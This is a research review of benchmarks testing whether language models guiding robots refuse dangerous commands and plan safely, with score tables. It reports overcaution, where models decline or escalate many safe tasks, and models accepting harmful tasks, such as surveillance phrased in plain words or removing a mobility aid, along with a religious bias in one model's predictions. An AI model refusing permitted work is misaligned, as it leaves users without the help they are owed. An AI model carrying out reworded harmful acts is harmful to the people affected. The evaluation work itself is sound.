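*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAFEL, a method with two tests. The first measures how often a model refuses unsafe commands. In the second, the model writes a plan, which is checked separately for whether the model interpreted the goal correctly, predicted what each action would change and put the steps in a workable order. The paper's set of 942 scenarios, EMBODYGUARD, includes openly malicious commands and innocent ones that the circumstances make dangerous. The 13 models tested often rejected the malicious commands but had trouble anticipating the less obvious dangers.

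*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark in which models judge whether an instruction is desirable in a given scene. Jindal and colleagues expanded it into ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenes based on American hospital reports, 287 short AI-generated videos, and 164 images that each come with a rule about the robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and several smaller models.

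| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, averaged over the three largest models |
| Judge whether an action would raise or lower the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Point only to objects that the rule allows | Rule broken in 38.6% of cases by the best model and 75% by the worst |

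The models did best when they only had to describe a danger. They did worse when they had to predict the effect of an action, and often broke the rules when they had to apply them to a picture. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. The smaller models generally did worse, which matters because robots often need small models that respond quickly. Giving the models more time to reason helped, but a robot may not have that time in an emergency, such as when a child is reaching for a hot pan.

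In one of the written scenes, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case and put it in his mouth. Models have to assess the action of telling the grandmother. So even in a test designed for robots, speaking to somebody counts as an action that can change the risk.

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the safety test ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 with a new set of robot models. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the test checks whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and says when a task is impossible. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the new reasoning model beat its rivals on two other physical safety tests, and that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. These are the company's own results. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots,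 calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because testing a model does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

The newest detailed scores come from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), which tested models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. A model could go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To make a "complete decision", it had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

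| Model | Went ahead with a harmful request | Did not simply go ahead with a safe task | Complete decisions, single image | Complete decisions, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 49.2% | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% | 41.7% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 75.4% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.0% | 53.8% | 23.3% | 13.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 24.8% | 26.1% | 19.6% | 9.6% |

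The middle two columns, before the column for complete decisions, are for single images. A tester who looked only at harmful requests would give Claude Opus 5.5 and InternVL3.5-8B the same perfect score, although one made more than twice as many complete decisions as the other. Six of the 16 models that Cui and colleagues started with never went ahead with a harmful request in the single-image tasks, and the rates of complete decisions for those six ranged from 23.3% to 56.1%. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, did worse than the general-purpose models in the table.

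Recognising the danger did not always lead to a workable next step. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra failed to propose one in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified the risk and chosen the right response. Software agents can similarly judge correctly that a step is unsafe and still take it.

The tasks were reasonably clear to people. When three more experts chose responses for a sample, their majority vote matched the reference answer in over 90% of cases. But AI had generated the images, another model graded the explanations and the proposed steps, and no robot carried out any actions.

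Training on 40,000 examples raised the share of complete decisions by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images. It also stopped the model from going ahead with harmful requests. In the sequences, however, the trained model did not simply go ahead with 71.9% of the safe tasks, and it too often called a person when it could have recovered by itself. An owner who gets many needless calls may start approving whatever the robot proposes.

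Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested six current models as robot planners. In their examples, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A filter for harmful text would probably not flag the words "carry the milk to the table". The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no benchmark that measured whether real robots did what real users wanted over repeated sessions, so all of these scores are indirect evidence of how robots would behave in everyday use.

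### Dangerous words and dangerous movements

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues showed how much the wording of a request can matter. They asked four chatbots from December 2023 to imagine controlling a robot and rate 31 harmful tasks. HuggingChat rated ten acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. None accepted "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes, an example of it described in plain words.

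Azeem and colleagues concluded that none of the four models was safe for general use on a robot. Their standard was strict: a single failure made a model unsafe. Probably no chatbot would meet that standard even as a chatbot. They also counted it as a failure if a model said that a harmful task was feasible, although that can be true. They ran each test once and used no robots. The models are now old, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The shower example is still a good reason to test models on descriptions of harmful acts as well as their names.

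The study also found a harm that limits on force would not prevent. When asked to predict how close people would want a robot to come, Mistral 7B predicted that Jewish people and atheists would want it to stay far away. A robot that used these predictions would treat people differently because of their religion, even if it complied with every limit on speed.

*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) looked for the difference between dangerous words and dangerous movements inside the models. The study used 600 household instructions, of which 300 were safe, 113 were openly dangerous, like "ignite the curtain", and 187 used harmless words but were physically dangerous, like "microwave an egg".

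Wang and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell safe instructions from openly dangerous ones, and another to tell safe instructions from physically dangerous ones. Each classifier picks out a direction in that activity. If both kinds of danger produced the same signal, the two directions should be close together. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, they were about 76° apart. When the researchers divided the dangerous instructions at random, the average angle was about 60°, and none of the 200 random divisions reached 76°.

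In the four Qwen2.5 models, the classifier trained on openly dangerous instructions caught 87% to 91% of new instructions of that kind but only 20% to 33% of the physically dangerous ones. A detector built from examples of dangerous wording is therefore likely to miss most physically dangerous instructions, such as one to microwave an egg. The classifier trained on physically dangerous instructions generalized better, catching 68% to 85% of the openly dangerous ones. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small filter for unsafe text, caught no instructions of either kind. It seems to have been built for other content, since it missed even openly dangerous instructions such as the one about the burning curtain.

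The evidence for two separate signals is weaker than the angles suggest. Wang and colleagues sorted the dangerous instructions with a list of 25 keywords, so the two groups differ in vocabulary as well as in the kind of danger. A random division removes both differences, so it can't show which one produced the larger angle. Word counts alone were enough to classify 79.8% of the instructions correctly as safe or dangerous.

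To deal with this, the researchers built a second set of instructions in which danger depends on combining an object with a place, such as a fork and a microwave. Word counts predicted danger in this set no better than chance. A classifier using the internal activity of the smallest model was right about 67% of the time on combinations it had not seen, compared with 54% to 58% for Qwen2.5 models that answered "safe" or "unsafe". This is fairly good evidence that the model's internal activity contains some information about physical danger. But this experiment doesn't repeat the comparison with dangerous wording, and all the models are small or old.

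### Whether a good score on text carries over

A good score on text tests is weak evidence that a robot using the same model will behave safely. The models that named the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes often broke simple rules about a robot's body, and models with perfect refusal scores varied widely in their complete decisions. In its model card, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 complies with content rules about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash but makes significant gains on physical safety tests. Physical safety can evidently improve without much change in what a model will write.

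The two kinds of score are probably still related. Larger models tend to do better on both, because knowing more about the world helps with advice and with planning. A bad text score can also rule a model out, for example if the model recommends mixing bleach and ammonia as a cleaner. A model that warns against mixing them has the necessary knowledge, but a cleaning robot still has to recognise the bottles and stop in time.

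Physical safety tests may also be useful for systems with no body. Jindal and colleagues designed ASIMOV-2.0 partly for assistants on smart glasses, which see the wearer's view and tell him what to do. Such an assistant is a text-only system, because its output has no physical effect unless the wearer acts on it. But a forager who hears "that one is fine" with his hand on a mushroom may pick it within a second, and a cook who hears "cut there" has even less time. For these products, testing only what the model refuses to say would miss much of the danger.
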